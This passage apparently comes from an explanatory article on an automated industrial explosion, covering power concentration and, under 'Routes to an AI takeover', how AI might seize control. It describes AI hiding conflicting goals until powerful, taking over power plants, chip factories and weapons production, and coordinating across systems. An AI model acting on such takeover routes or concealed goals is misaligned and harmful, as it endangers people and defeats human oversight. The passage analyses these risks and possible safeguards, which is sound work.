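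Inside a country, Binder fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their people, and rulers who owned automated industry might be able to do the same. Forethought adds that even dictators currently need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. An army and bureaucracy of obedient machines would remove this check.

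Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it is still a democracy. Citizens might likewise keep their influence if they owned shares in the machines, or if courts and legislatures controlled the automated army. Binder also expects the early boom to draw more people into factories, which would give workers some bargaining power for a few years. But shares and votes protect citizens only as far as institutions enforce them, and a small group that controlled the machines could use them to help seize those institutions.

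### Routes to an AI takeover

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a faster industrial explosion could allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so involve controlling new physical infrastructure. Today an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity and replacement chips. In a closed automated economy, machines could maintain the power plants and chip factories themselves. An AI might also use factories it controls to build weapons.

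This requires more than automated factories. AI systems would need goals that conflicted with human interests, and they would have to hide those goals or overcome the people trying to stop them. If many separate systems ran the economy, they would also have to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the danger as substantial because there is no agreed method for aligning very capable AI, and such an AI might behave well only until it had enough power.

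The speed of industrial growth matters less for some kinds of AI takeover. An AI that could seize power through hacking, persuasion or a biological weapon might not need to wait for an industrial explosion, although it would still need people or robots to keep its hardware running afterwards. If a takeover depended on robots and factories, slower growth would give people more time to notice a problem. People could also keep some essential part of the economy, such as chip production, under separate human control, though this would slow growth.
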